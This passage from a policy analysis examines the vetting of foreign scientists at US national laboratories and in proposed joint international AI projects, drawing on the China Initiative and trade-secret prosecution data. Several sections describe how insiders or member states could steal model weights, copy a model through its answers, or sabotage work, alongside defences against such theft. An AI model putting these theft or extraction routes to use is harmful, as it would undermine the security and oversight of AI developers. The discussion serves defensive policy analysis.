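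The Order and the statute differ on permanent residents, which could affect many people. The Order defines a foreign national as anyone without US citizenship or nationality, so on a plain reading its ban covers Chinese citizens with green cards. The statute allows officials to admit them but doesn't require it, so the department could lawfully be stricter. The department may only have meant to restate the law, in which case green card holders would go through the normal review. The scientist in the example has no green card, so she needs a waiver on either reading, and the department can grant one only if all four of the statute's conditions are met.

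The statute also lets officials admit anyone to parts of a site that neither serve the nuclear security agency's mission nor receive money for it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that officials may apply the ban to only part of a mixed-use building. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore used for both weapons research and basic science, is one example. The Order's reference to "any facility" seems to leave less room for such exceptions.

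Two other exceptions cover international inspectors and people taking part in exchanges under treaties to prevent the spread of weapons. These exceptions seem to address at least part of the Biden White House's objection that a ban would hinder talks with Chinese and Russian experts.

Richmond said the laboratory directors were ready to apply the ban. She thought they might have to dismiss nearly a thousand people, whom a rival could then recruit, but she was unsure of the number and may have been thinking of the department's wider layoffs. Congress could still change the rules. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed a defence bill for fiscal 2027 and a Senate committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

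### The Genesis Mission and AI companies

In their January letter, the senators asked for a ban to protect the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a role for partners in industry and universities but gives no separate rules for vetting users. Since Order 142.3C covers remote use of the department's technology, foreign users would presumably go through the same checks as other applicants.

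The user-facility exemption could matter a great deal for AI because several of the department's largest supercomputers are user facilities. A Chinese citizen with an ordinary user agreement might therefore be able to train an AI model on one without a Risk Matrix review, even though Richmond listed AI among the especially risky fields. She would still need an indices check, and export controls would still apply. The department could close this gap by applying the matrix to large AI training runs wherever they take place, a much smaller change than banning a nationality.

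Private AI companies have fewer ways to check their staff. They can verify identity, employment history and criminal records, but they can't search intelligence files without the government's help. Export law requires them to consider nationality, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export") and may require a licence. Companies can also monitor employees after hiring them, which matters in cases like Linwei Ding's.

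### Who can overrule counterintelligence

Supporters of a ban reasonably complain that the person who approves a visiting physicist may work for the laboratory that wants to bring him in. For most requests from countries of risk, the head of the local office can delegate approval to the laboratory director, who can delegate it to another US citizen on the laboratory's staff. That person cannot delegate it further, and the director remains accountable.

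Counterintelligence officers advise on these requests but cannot veto them. If the approver disagrees with their assessment, the head of the local office decides. If that official also disagrees with the counterintelligence officers, the dispute goes to a headquarters official responsible for the laboratory and then, if necessary, to an Under Secretary. The official who decides at each stage also has research programmes to run.

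A good argument for this arrangement is that a security office with a veto would probably refuse too many people, for the same reason that officials may be reluctant to sign waivers. Under the Order, a laboratory that wants to ignore a warning must defend that decision to a superior. Even Dabbar said that the laboratories' counterintelligence officers generally worked well and the main problem was who could approve a request.

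Richmond said that disagreements between a laboratory and its intelligence officers would come to her, and that she saw no concerning ones. The two sides may rarely have disagreed about anything serious. Officers may also have learned to drop objections they expected to lose, or managers may have settled the disputes before they reached her.

Dabbar's alternative would create a bottleneck. Senator Lee's office reported about 3,200 short visits and long assignments by Chinese nationals for 2025. An Under Secretary who had to approve each one personally would decide about thirteen cases every working day, not counting Russians or job applicants. At that rate, personal approval would add little scrutiny. Reserving senior approval for restricted subjects, as the Order does, seems a better use of an official's time, provided the matrix lists the right subjects.

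The rules also do little about Senator Cotton's worry that someone rejected by one laboratory can try the next. A completed indices check is valid at other laboratories for two years, but the Order does not make one laboratory's refusal binding on the others. The central database records refusals, so a careful approver could presumably find an earlier one.

The Order does not require the department to publish how many people it refuses or how many of them were spies. In 2018 Congress told the department to try running its own background reviews alongside those of the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The department had to report how effective and how fast each was, according to the U.S. Code, but only to congressional committees. Dabbar also mentioned a classified evaluation of the department's counterintelligence arrangements by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the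 government. Officials may therefore know more than the public does about how well the reviews work. Publishing the number of refusals would be a start, but it would be less useful than the report Congress requested because it would not show how many spies the reviews had stopped.

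## The case for a mixed staff with limited access

Each member of a joint facility will want its own people inside, so some supporters of joint projects accept staff from every member, including rival states, and focus on protecting particular information. For example, a Chinese engineer might run experiments on the shared model and read the safety results, but neither she nor her American colleagues could copy the weights.

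The first argument is that a member state with a right to the results seems to have little reason to steal them. Its scientists can also reassure their government about what the project is building. If they are kept out, they may build a competitor at home.

### Membership and staff in the main proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closest to this position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper describes a single laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI, while member countries ban such work everywhere else. The United States and China could sponsor it together, and any other country, including Russia, could join. Scientists would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, under "strict background checks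 and lifestyle monitoring". So even this plan keeps vetting and adds limits on access.

The three authors acknowledge that including everyone may conflict with security. They would let many countries take part in the ban on outside work but allow few people into the most advanced research. They would choose those people by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and national balance. They do not say what happens if every qualified candidate from one member fails the checks. *Taking control* (2023), a later version of the plan, proposes hiring researchers from around the world and requiring clearances. Governments issue clearances, so the members would still have to agree on whose to accept.

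The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had about 130,000 workers at its peak. It kept its secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that secrets can hold. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls Klaus Fuchs perhaps the most important spy in the project. Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship, and several other Soviet spies were Americans, so a rule against Soviet citizens would have stopped none of them. Tighter limits on what Fuchs could see might have reduced the damage, though a physicist working on the bomb's design had to know a good deal about it.

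Belfield himself draws the opposite lesson for AI. He thinks the risks of espionage and model theft make a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". He proposes that the United States build frontier AI on American soil with its allies and leading companies, and that American security agencies take charge of personnel.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The United States would lead it, with its closest intelligence partners and the countries that make chips joining early. He hopes that every country will eventually join, and says the question of China "can't be postponed for too long". He doesn't discuss how to vet individuals.

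Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar list of founders and would encourage China to join later, on the assumption that Washington would reject China as a founder. It leaves Taiwan off the list to make Chinese membership more likely.

Other proposals are for groups of friendly states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent but too little computing power to compete alone. The group deliberately excludes both the United States and China. National security would be a factor in setting levels of participation, but the paper doesn't cover staff vetting.

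The European plans are more specific. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with EU and neighbouring states plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and limiting full membership to trusted allies. Other partners could work on less sensitive research. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, suggests occasional tests of employees' integrity and a programme to detect insider threats. It also proposes considering a country's rule of law before giving it access to sensitive work.

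| Proposal | China | Russia | Staff and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Possible sponsor | Could join, like any country | Background checks, lifestyle monitoring, separate compartments |
| Brundage | Hoped for after the start | Included only in the hope that all countries join | No individual vetting described; secrets divided among teams |
| Forethought | Encouraged to join, but not as a founder | Not a founder; could join if it accepts the rules | Very strong security; weights divided among founders |
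| Belfield | Left out | Left out | American agencies run personnel security |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Left out | Not mentioned | No vetting described |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Outside the founding group | Outside the founding group | Access by trust and clearance; more vetting if AI becomes more dangerous |

The proposals that would admit China are vague about vetting, where they most need detail. Hausenloy and colleagues call for background checks without explaining who could check a scientist from a closed state. The European proposals are more thorough on personnel security, but they mostly avoid the problem by choosing members who already trust one another.

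### What a member might still want to steal

The argument from shared ownership works for finished results that every member receives at the same time. If China gets a new materials model on the same day as the United States, a Chinese scientist gains little by smuggling it out a week early. But most of these plans would share much less. Hausenloy and colleagues would have research vetted before it reached other scientists, even those from member countries. Belfield considers letting members use the model remotely, without a right to keep a copy, or sending the weights to licensed organisations under monitoring.

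A member's intelligence service could therefore still want a private copy of the weights. It could use the copy before the official release, without the other members seeing what it asked, and keep it if the member left the project. Petropoulos and colleagues would allow the project to expel a member for transferring technology without permission. Expulsion might deter some thefts, but it wouldn't get the weights back.

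If engineers can make it work, Forethought suggests encrypting the weights, giving each founding member a part, and requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can unlock them. In a common version of this technique, the project locks the file with a key and splits the key into shares. With nine founders, any six shares would rebuild the key, while five would reveal nothing about it. This would protect a stored copy well, even against the country hosting the data centre. But the computers normally have to unlock the weights to run the model, and an insider could try to copy them then. Some chips have protected areas meant to prevent this, but Brundage noted that a full-size model wouldn't fit inside them.

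An agent might also want the model for uses that the agreement forbids. If the members agree to use it only for civilian research, a government that wants help with cyberattacks has a strong reason to steal a model it can already use for chemistry. Belfield compares licensed users of the weights to nuclear power stations, which inspectors monitor so that nobody diverts the fuel.

Information about colleagues would be valuable too. After a year in the same office, an agent would know who has debts, who is unhappy at work and whose parents live in a country where someone could threaten them. Her government could use this long after the project had published its results. Rival governments would worry about the Americans for the same reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that American law has allowed the government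 to take in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families. In 1992, Congress added up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beijing might reasonably fear that some of its best people wouldn't come home.

Finally, an agent could damage the work itself. Brundage worries that a member with a secret AI project might use its votes to slow the shared project while its own catches up. An engineer could do the same less visibly through sabotage. Brundage wants the project to be clear about who may know how a model behaves and who may change it. The second group should probably be much smaller, and a right to the results doesn't justify including anyone in it.

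### Staff as witnesses

The argument from reassurance is stronger. Brundage wants the world to be confident that if the project's leaders lie about its systems, staff who know better will quickly expose them. If the director denied that a large training run was under way, Chinese engineers who worked on the computers could tell their government otherwise. This would make the project safer, even though other members' intelligence officers would call it a leak. A joint project could therefore let staff report certain facts home, such as the size and timing of training runs, but forbid them to report methods.

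Belfield agrees that secrets of this kind are harder to keep in a joint project. Its members would have to tell one another when a training run will happen, how long it will last, and how much computing power and what data it will use. But he thinks an alliance could share some of this information, along with edited safety tests, with an adversary that isn't a member, which would give the adversary some reassurance without putting its people on the staff.

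States have often relied on inspection instead of shared employment. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites to measure explosions while both countries were still building weapons. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that even an all-American project develop ways to verify a future AI agreement and work with other countries on shared standards. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for separate American and Chinese verification, and would require its inspection body to give the US government everything it learned.

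Resident staff have one clear advantage over these arrangements, which is that visitors mostly see what their hosts prepare for them, while an engineer who is there every day notices when half the computers are busy with a job that isn't on the schedule. But she can report only on what she can see, and limits on access reduce that. Brundage would divide secret methods among teams to reduce the "blast radius" of a leak. He concedes that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, which might then have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else.

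A facility could ease this conflict by separating the facts that matter for trust from those that help a competitor. Every member's staff could see the training schedule, the electricity use and the rules for the model's behaviour, while only a few teams saw the methods. Belfield describes a stronger assurance, in which the chips won't start a large training run until every party has approved it cryptographically. However, a member with a secret project of its own could then delay the shared one by withholding approval.

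None of this would reveal what a member was doing at home. Chinese staff in Geneva could watch the shared computers, but not a secret American data centre in Nevada.

### Whether exclusion creates a rival

Forethought lists racing or conflict as a likely drawback of a project without China. According to Belfield, an excluded state that can't win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or use threats that might include cyberattacks and even military strikes. He expects an alliance to frighten such a state less than a purely American project would, because a surprise attack would be harder to arrange in secret with allies and companies involved. He ranks an allied project as more peaceful than a national one but less secure.

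Excluding China would probably give it another reason to build its own frontier AI, but it already has plenty. Joining a shared facility wouldn't oblige China to stop, and returning staff could help it improve its own models. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid departing scientists from working on similar projects, but a court in Beijing might not enforce that rule against a Chinese laboratory.

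For this reason, the more ambitious plans don't rely on staffing to prevent a rival project. Forethought proposes that members ban frontier training outside the shared project and cut off AI trade with countries that refuse to stop such training. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that cloud companies block large training runs and that advanced chips be tracked. If these controls worked, they would restrain a rival whether or not its citizens worked in the laboratory. Giving the rival places on the staff might still persuade it to accept the controls, which seems to be the best version of this argument.

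### How far the case for open research reaches

Supporters of mixed staffs can also cite an older American policy, NSDD-189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 in response to Soviet use of American science. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work rather than restrict it in other ways. The reasoning was that American science gained more from the free exchange of ideas than it lost to foreign readers.

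JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, returned to the question in a 2019 report for the National Science Foundation. The group found real problems with researchers who hid foreign ties, but thought universities could deal with many of these problems as breaches of research integrity. It supported the 1985 principles and advised against new controls on broad areas of basic research.

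These arguments cover less of a joint AI project than they may seem to. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and it explicitly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Unreleased weights and secret training methods are outside that definition. If nobody will publish the results, one can't argue that a foreign scientist would have read them anyway.

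Some of the project's work could still be open. Juijn and colleagues would put most research, including work on how models reach their answers, in a lower security tier where scientists from almost anywhere could contribute. Brundage also thinks secrecy about most of the project is unnecessary and may do harm, because outside experts couldn't criticise its security plans. Belfield warns against secrecy with an example from the 1950s, when it helped produce the false American belief that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles than the United States.

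The line is hard to draw, though, because safety research can also make AI more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same ability from a smaller and more understandable model. Applying the method to the largest existing models might make them far more capable. A project that opened all its safety work to every member would sometimes give away what it most wanted to protect.

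### Weights on a disk and methods in the head

The main objection to limited access is that an insider needs only one successful theft. The weights may fit on a portable drive, and guards cannot detect a training method that a researcher has memorized.

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed the scale of five security levels that is usually used to judge such defences. Juijn and colleagues match each level to the attackers it should stop and roughly estimate those attackers' resources.

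| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached security level 3. China's intelligence services could mount an attack that only level 5 might stop. In a joint project, some of the people they targeted would work beside Chinese colleagues with valid passes, so the facility would need to defend against a highly capable state and an insider at the same time.

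A project with a mixed staff couldn't simply copy the rules of secure government sites. Belfield points out that many of these sites require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to have no close friends or family in adversarial states. Those rules would exclude most of the rival's scientists.

Nevo has a good reply, at least about the weights. He told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Other researchers could send the model instructions and receive answers without handling the file.

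The facility could also limit how much data leaves the secure system. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and each account can send out one gigabyte a day. One thief would need about five and a half years to copy them, but ten working together would need less than seven months, so somebody would still have to watch for unusual patterns. The limit also wouldn't stop someone with direct access to the hardware.

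The small group with direct access would remain a problem. If it includes the rival's nationals, they might steal the weights. If it doesn't, the rival has no witnesses where it most needs them. Mixed pairs, in which neither person can act alone, seem the most promising compromise.

Outside users are also a risk. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. A member with generous remote access could, without any help from staff, collect the shared model's answers and use them to train a smaller model to imitate it.

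Methods are harder to protect than weights. If a project divides its methods among teams, one person can reveal only some of them, but a government with agents in several teams could combine what they learn. A project with a mixed staff could realistically try to keep its weights from a rival member, but it should expect that member to learn many of its methods.

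## What the China Initiative found, and why it was closed

The Energy Department does not publish how many spies its reviews have stopped, so evidence on whether ties to China help identify people who steal technology has to come from criminal cases. Many of these come from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to 23 February 2022 and aimed to catch people who stole technology for China. In universities, though, prosecutors mostly charged scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or money, and several of the best-known cases collapsed.

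### From stolen secrets to grant forms

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, set up the programme to counter what officials called aggressive Chinese efforts to steal American technology and spy on companies and researchers (Tucker, 2022, *U.S. drops name of Trump's 'China Initiative' counter-espionage effort after criticism*). Its stated targets were hacking, trade secret theft and economic espionage. Stealing a trade secret is a crime in the United States whoever benefits. Economic espionage carries heavier penalties, but prosecutors must also prove a foreign link, which they failed to do in the espionage case against Linwei Ding.

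About three years after the launch, MIT Technology Review built a public database of the cases from Justice Department announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. Its reporters counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Research integrity, which mostly means telling a funder the truth about foreign posts and money, was the subject of none of the 2018 cases but half of the new cases by 2020.

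The Wire China, citing the magazine's investigation, reported that about 20 of the people indicted were US-based academics and that prosecutors charged only one of them with stealing secrets. The others faced charges such as grant fraud, lying on tax forms and failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions.

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence of who steals than it seems. Investigators in a programme about China looked for people with links to China, so most of the people they caught would have such links, whatever the share among all thieves. The database also relies heavily on cases that the Justice Department chose to announce. The department has publicised trade-secret charges against people with Chinese names much more often than charges against people with Western names, so the database may overstate the Chinese share.

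Undisclosed funding is probably easier to prove than theft. A prosecutor can compare a grant application with a contract from a Chinese university and show that the application doesn't mention the contract, without having to prove that a secret existed or was stolen. Prosecutors also had plenty of leads, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was already looking into hundreds of professors with links to Chinese recruitment programmes.

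Some officials thought the effect on other scientists was useful in itself. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts and a member of the programme's steering committee, said of the NIH's letters that "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people aware of the problem.

The China Initiative provides little evidence that scientists who hide paid ties to a rival state also steal. A hidden salary is still a reasonable concern, because it gives a scientist a second employer whose interests may conflict with the first employer's, and because the scientist has deceived whoever pays for the research. That is why Geraldine Richmond relied so much on disclosure when she defended the national laboratories' rules.

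### Four professors

Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the best-known defendant whose case never reached trial. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with concealing Chinese connections when he applied for federal money. They dropped the case 371 days later, after a period Chen called a "living hell". Tucker reported that the Energy Department had given prosecutors information suggesting that its forms had not required Chen to disclose some of what he left out.

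Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic in the programme to go to trial. Prosecutors said he had hidden his relationship with a Chinese university while taking research money from NASA. The trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge threw out all the charges. The university later offered him his job back.

Of the cases that failed, the one against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lasted longest. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of fraud and one of making a false statement about a post at a Chinese university. The trial judge overturned the fraud convictions. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction because prosecutors hadn't shown that the statement could have affected any funding decision.

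Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, is the only one of the four whose conviction stood. In December 2021 a jury found him guilty of hiding his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to six months of home confinement and a fine, with no further time in prison.

Prosecutors did not accuse any of these men of stealing secrets, and only Lieber is not of Chinese descent. These four famous cases are not a fair sample, and the programme did win convictions in others. Chen's case matters to any facility that relies on disclosure, because the department that issued the forms and the prosecutors who enforced them disagreed about what an applicant had to declare. This could easily happen again in a joint project between governments that define "affiliation" differently.

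### A quarter-century of trade-secret cases

Cases about grant forms can't show whether ties to China help identify thieves, so it helps to look at people accused of theft. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, Kim (2021) studied every available case from 1996 to 2020 under the act, which covers both trade-secret theft and economic espionage. There were 276 defendants in 190 cases. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, did the study with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation that campaigns against ethnic profiling.

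Court files rarely record race, so Kim and his helpers inferred it from names. They counted 137 defendants with Western names (including Hispanic and Eastern European names), 104 with Chinese names and 25 with other Asian names. They treated defendants as US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign.

Prosecutors said that 46 per cent of the defendants had stolen for people or organisations in China. That is a large share for one country, and it supports the view that China is the main foreign threat. But 42 per cent had allegedly stolen for an American person or business. A facility that looked only for foreign ties would have missed that group, though a joint project might reasonably worry less about theft for a local start-up than about theft for a rival state.

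Kim's figures also allow a rough test of a nationality ban. He found that 44 per cent of the defendants of Chinese descent, about 46 people, were Chinese nationals. A ban on Chinese nationals would have excluded at most about a sixth of all defendants, since some of the 46 were outside the reach of American courts when prosecutors charged them. The share could be higher if Kim's method counted many Chinese citizens as Americans. The ban would have excluded a larger share of those accused of stealing for China, which is the comparison its supporters would prefer.

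The two largest groups fared differently in court.

| | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of a false statement or similar offence | 11% | 25% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 22% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Average sentence after conviction | 12 months | 27 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 51% | 83% |

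The first row matters most for vetting. Prosecutors failed more than twice as often with defendants who had Chinese names, though the failure rates should be about equal if they required equally strong evidence before charging anyone. Foreigners don't account for the whole gap, because the failure rate for Chinese Americans was 31 per cent. This suggests that officials accepted somewhat weaker evidence when deciding whether to charge people with a tie to China.

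Another possible explanation is that thefts with a foreign link are harder to prove, since the witnesses may be in Shanghai or the government may not want to reveal secret evidence in court. Kim acknowledges that guilty people sometimes go free, but his claim that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused" goes further than his data. He also couldn't compare the value of what people stole, so the longer sentences may partly reflect bigger thefts.

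Three-quarters of the defendants with Chinese names whose cases had finished were convicted of theft, fraud or another serious crime, so the Chinese cases were not mostly baseless. Only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled. That defendant was a Chinese citizen, but 25 other Chinese citizens stayed to face their charges.

Only 3 per cent of the cases involved secrets from academic or government research institutions. Kim attributes this to academics publishing their work, which leaves them few secrets to steal. A joint AI laboratory would be more like the companies that were the victims in most of the cases, because it would have secrets to steal.

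### The people nobody charged

To learn whether a tie to China is a useful warning sign, an assessor would need to know what share of people with such ties steal, and what share of people without them do. A list of defendants gives neither figure, because it leaves out honest staff and thieves who weren't caught.

Kim's 104 defendants with Chinese names come to about four a year for the whole country. Even if the true number of thieves were many times higher, almost everyone with a Chinese background would still be innocent. Congressman Lance Gooden, who sponsored a bill to revive the programme, argued that so many defendants were Chinese because the Communist Party prefers to recruit people of Chinese origin. He may well be right, but a laboratory would learn very little from that about a particular scientist who has applied for a job.

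Charges also follow official priorities. Between 1996 and 2008, people of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of the defendants in Kim's data. Since 2009 they have been the majority. Chinese theft may have grown during those years, as trade between China and the United States did. Investigators may also have started to look harder, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

Many investigations never become public cases. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in early 2022 that the bureau opened a new case against Chinese intelligence operations about every twelve hours. That is roughly 730 a year, compared with 77 cases in the magazine's database for about three years. Supporters of the programme could attribute the difference to spying that never reaches a court, since counterintelligence officers often prefer to watch a spy or quietly block one, while critics could attribute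 it to suspicions that come to nothing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth without the files.

The criminal record also says nothing about knowledge that people lawfully take home, because there is no crime to charge.

Judging by the programme's record, an undeclared job or grant in China is a reason to question a member of laboratory staff, and sometimes to dismiss them for dishonesty, but it is poor evidence of theft. A facility can't use the record to estimate how likely a Chinese applicant is to steal, although people on both sides of the argument have used it that way.

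### Two readings of the closure

Matthew Olsen began reviewing the programme soon after he took charge of the Justice Department's National Security Division in November 2021. Olsen (2022) ended it in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, in which he said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. But he thought putting the cases under one heading had created a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct linked to China, or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He replaced the programme with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

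Olsen told reporters he did not believe investigators had targeted professors because of their ethnicity. In the speech, he didn't say whether the standard for bringing charges had slipped. He described the review as forward-looking and did not judge individual cases.

Olsen's new rules for academic cases suggest that the programme's name was not the only problem. Lawyers from his division would actively supervise these cases. They would examine the evidence that a scientist had meant to deceive, whether the false statement mattered, and how the case affected national or economic security. They would then consider whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form and settled the matter with the funder would be less likely to face prosecution. Under these rules, prosecutors were to look for the weakness that ended Tao's case, a false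 statement that made no difference to the funder.

Senator Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, drew the opposite conclusion. In a letter sent five days after the speech, Grassley (2022) accused Olsen of making the country less safe to satisfy criticism he knew was wrong. He said Olsen had conceded that every accusation of racism was unfounded and that no Chinese espionage case had been improper. Gooden later made a similar claim about the review. Olsen did not go that far in the speech. Grassley's better complaint was about process. Olsen had held listening sessions with the programme's critics but apparently not with its supporters.

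Grassley also cited Justice Department figures. About 80 per cent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. The 80 per cent figure compares China only with other foreign beneficiaries and leaves out thefts for American firms, because economic espionage by definition requires a foreign link. It also describes a small group, since Kim found only 31 people charged with the offence in almost 25 years. The 60 per cent figure is higher than Kim's 46 per cent, perhaps because "some connection" is a looser test than stealing for someone in China, and perhaps because the Chinese share has grown.

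Both men agreed that China was the leading threat. Olsen kept the pending academic cases going and said he was taking no tools "off the table". They disagreed mainly about whether a programme named after one country helped. Olsen argued partly on security grounds that losing the trust of Chinese Americans cut investigators off from people Beijing targets.

### Attempts to bring it back

House Republicans have tried several times to restore the programme. By 2024 they had included the proposal in spending bills, and the Asian American Scholar Forum (2024) was campaigning against it as discriminatory and ineffective. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a separate bill to create a "CCP Initiative" with much the same aims (McKenzie, 2024, *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative*). Twenty-three Democrats voted for it, most of them in competitive districts. The Biden White House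 opposed the bill, and it did not become law.

The next attempt came through the fiscal 2026 budget. The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), listed "re-establishment of the DOJ China Initiative" among the bill's measures against China. Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 groups backed a letter against it, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. In its summary of the following year's bill, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the committee promises to sustain "research security efforts" but does not mention the programme.

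Similar investigations may now be happening without the China Initiative name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". According to Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, he described a large rise in federal and state investigations of scientists with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Officers had searched the homes of some of his clients and stopped others at the border. Fisher's account is a useful warning, but it is based on the people who hire him, so it can't show how common these investigations are nationally.

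Clay Zhu, a lawyer in California, said at the same event that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution towards civil enforcement, which is less visible and in his view more effective. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) also describes a criminal case against Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University. Officers arrested him at a Chicago airport in November 2025 and accused him of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing his Communist Party membership. He pleaded guilty to smuggling the following April, after four months in detention, and the government deported him.

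Xiang's crime was smuggling a biological sample rather than stealing a secret, so his case adds little to the evidence on theft. The shift Zhu describes may make that evidence worse. A civil case requires less proof than a criminal one, and an investigation that ends in a quiet settlement or a lost visa leaves few public records to count. The funding bans of 2026 require no finding about the individual scientist.

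### Scientists who left, and scientists who stayed away

The harm the programme did is hard to measure because so much else happened at the same time. The most quoted figures are that about 900 Chinese-born scientists left the United States in 2010 and more than 2,600 left in 2021. NextShark cites this as evidence that the programme drove people out, but the programme began only in late 2018, so much of the rise may have come before it. The number of Chinese scientists working in America may also have grown, and China was recruiting hard. A fair test would compare the trend just before the launch with the trend just after it, though the pandemic would still distort the comparison.

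Most Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates still stay in the United States, but those who leave may include some of the people the country least wants working for a rival.

Some scientists' careers suffered even though they were never charged with a crime. By June 2020, 54 scientists had lost their jobs because of the NIH's inquiry into foreign ties, according to a report in Science that Kim's study cites. The inquiry was separate from the Justice Department's programme, though the two overlapped. Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, took her own life in July 2024 after a long investigation. Outsiders cannot know what part the investigation played in her death.

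Joint research also appears to have suffered. *China Initiative Still Haunted*, an analysis of medical papers from 2014 to 2024, found that NIH-funded work with both American and Chinese authors had declined significantly since 2019. The programme could explain the decline, but so could the NIH's own inquiry and the closing of borders in 2020. The author couldn't check whether the NIH had singled out people of Chinese origin, because the agency had no data on citizenship or national origin for the 651 allegations it received.

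AI has more to lose from this than most fields. MacroPolo, an American research group, classified researchers with papers at a leading AI conference by where they had taken their first degree. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 29 per cent of the top tier in 2019 and 47 per cent in 2022. Among top-tier researchers working at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in the United States.

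The United States has lost a leading scientist to suspicion before. The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen left California in 1955, his American career over, after officials accused him of being a Communist sympathiser but never charged him with a crime. Gary Locke, a former American ambassador to China, recalls the case in his introduction to Kim's study and quotes a navy secretary who called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

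There is also a less visible harm to security. Olsen described Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese government campaign to force some people in America to return to China. Its agents threatened one man's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him that the family would be harmed if he stayed. They wanted the man himself, not his employer's files, but the same methods would work on a scientist with access to model weights.

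A Chinese researcher whose visitor makes a veiled threat about her father's pension can report it to her laboratory or keep quiet. If she reports it, the security office can take her off sensitive work for a while, warn her colleagues and perhaps help her family. But if she has watched a colleague lose a year to accusations over a form, she might decide that it is safest to tell nobody, and the laboratory would lose its best chance of learning about the approach.

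## How well screening detects spies

If staff keep quiet about approaches from abroad, a laboratory has to find spies through its own checks. How well these checks work depends on their accuracy and on how common spies are. When spies are rare, even a fairly accurate check flags mostly innocent people.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

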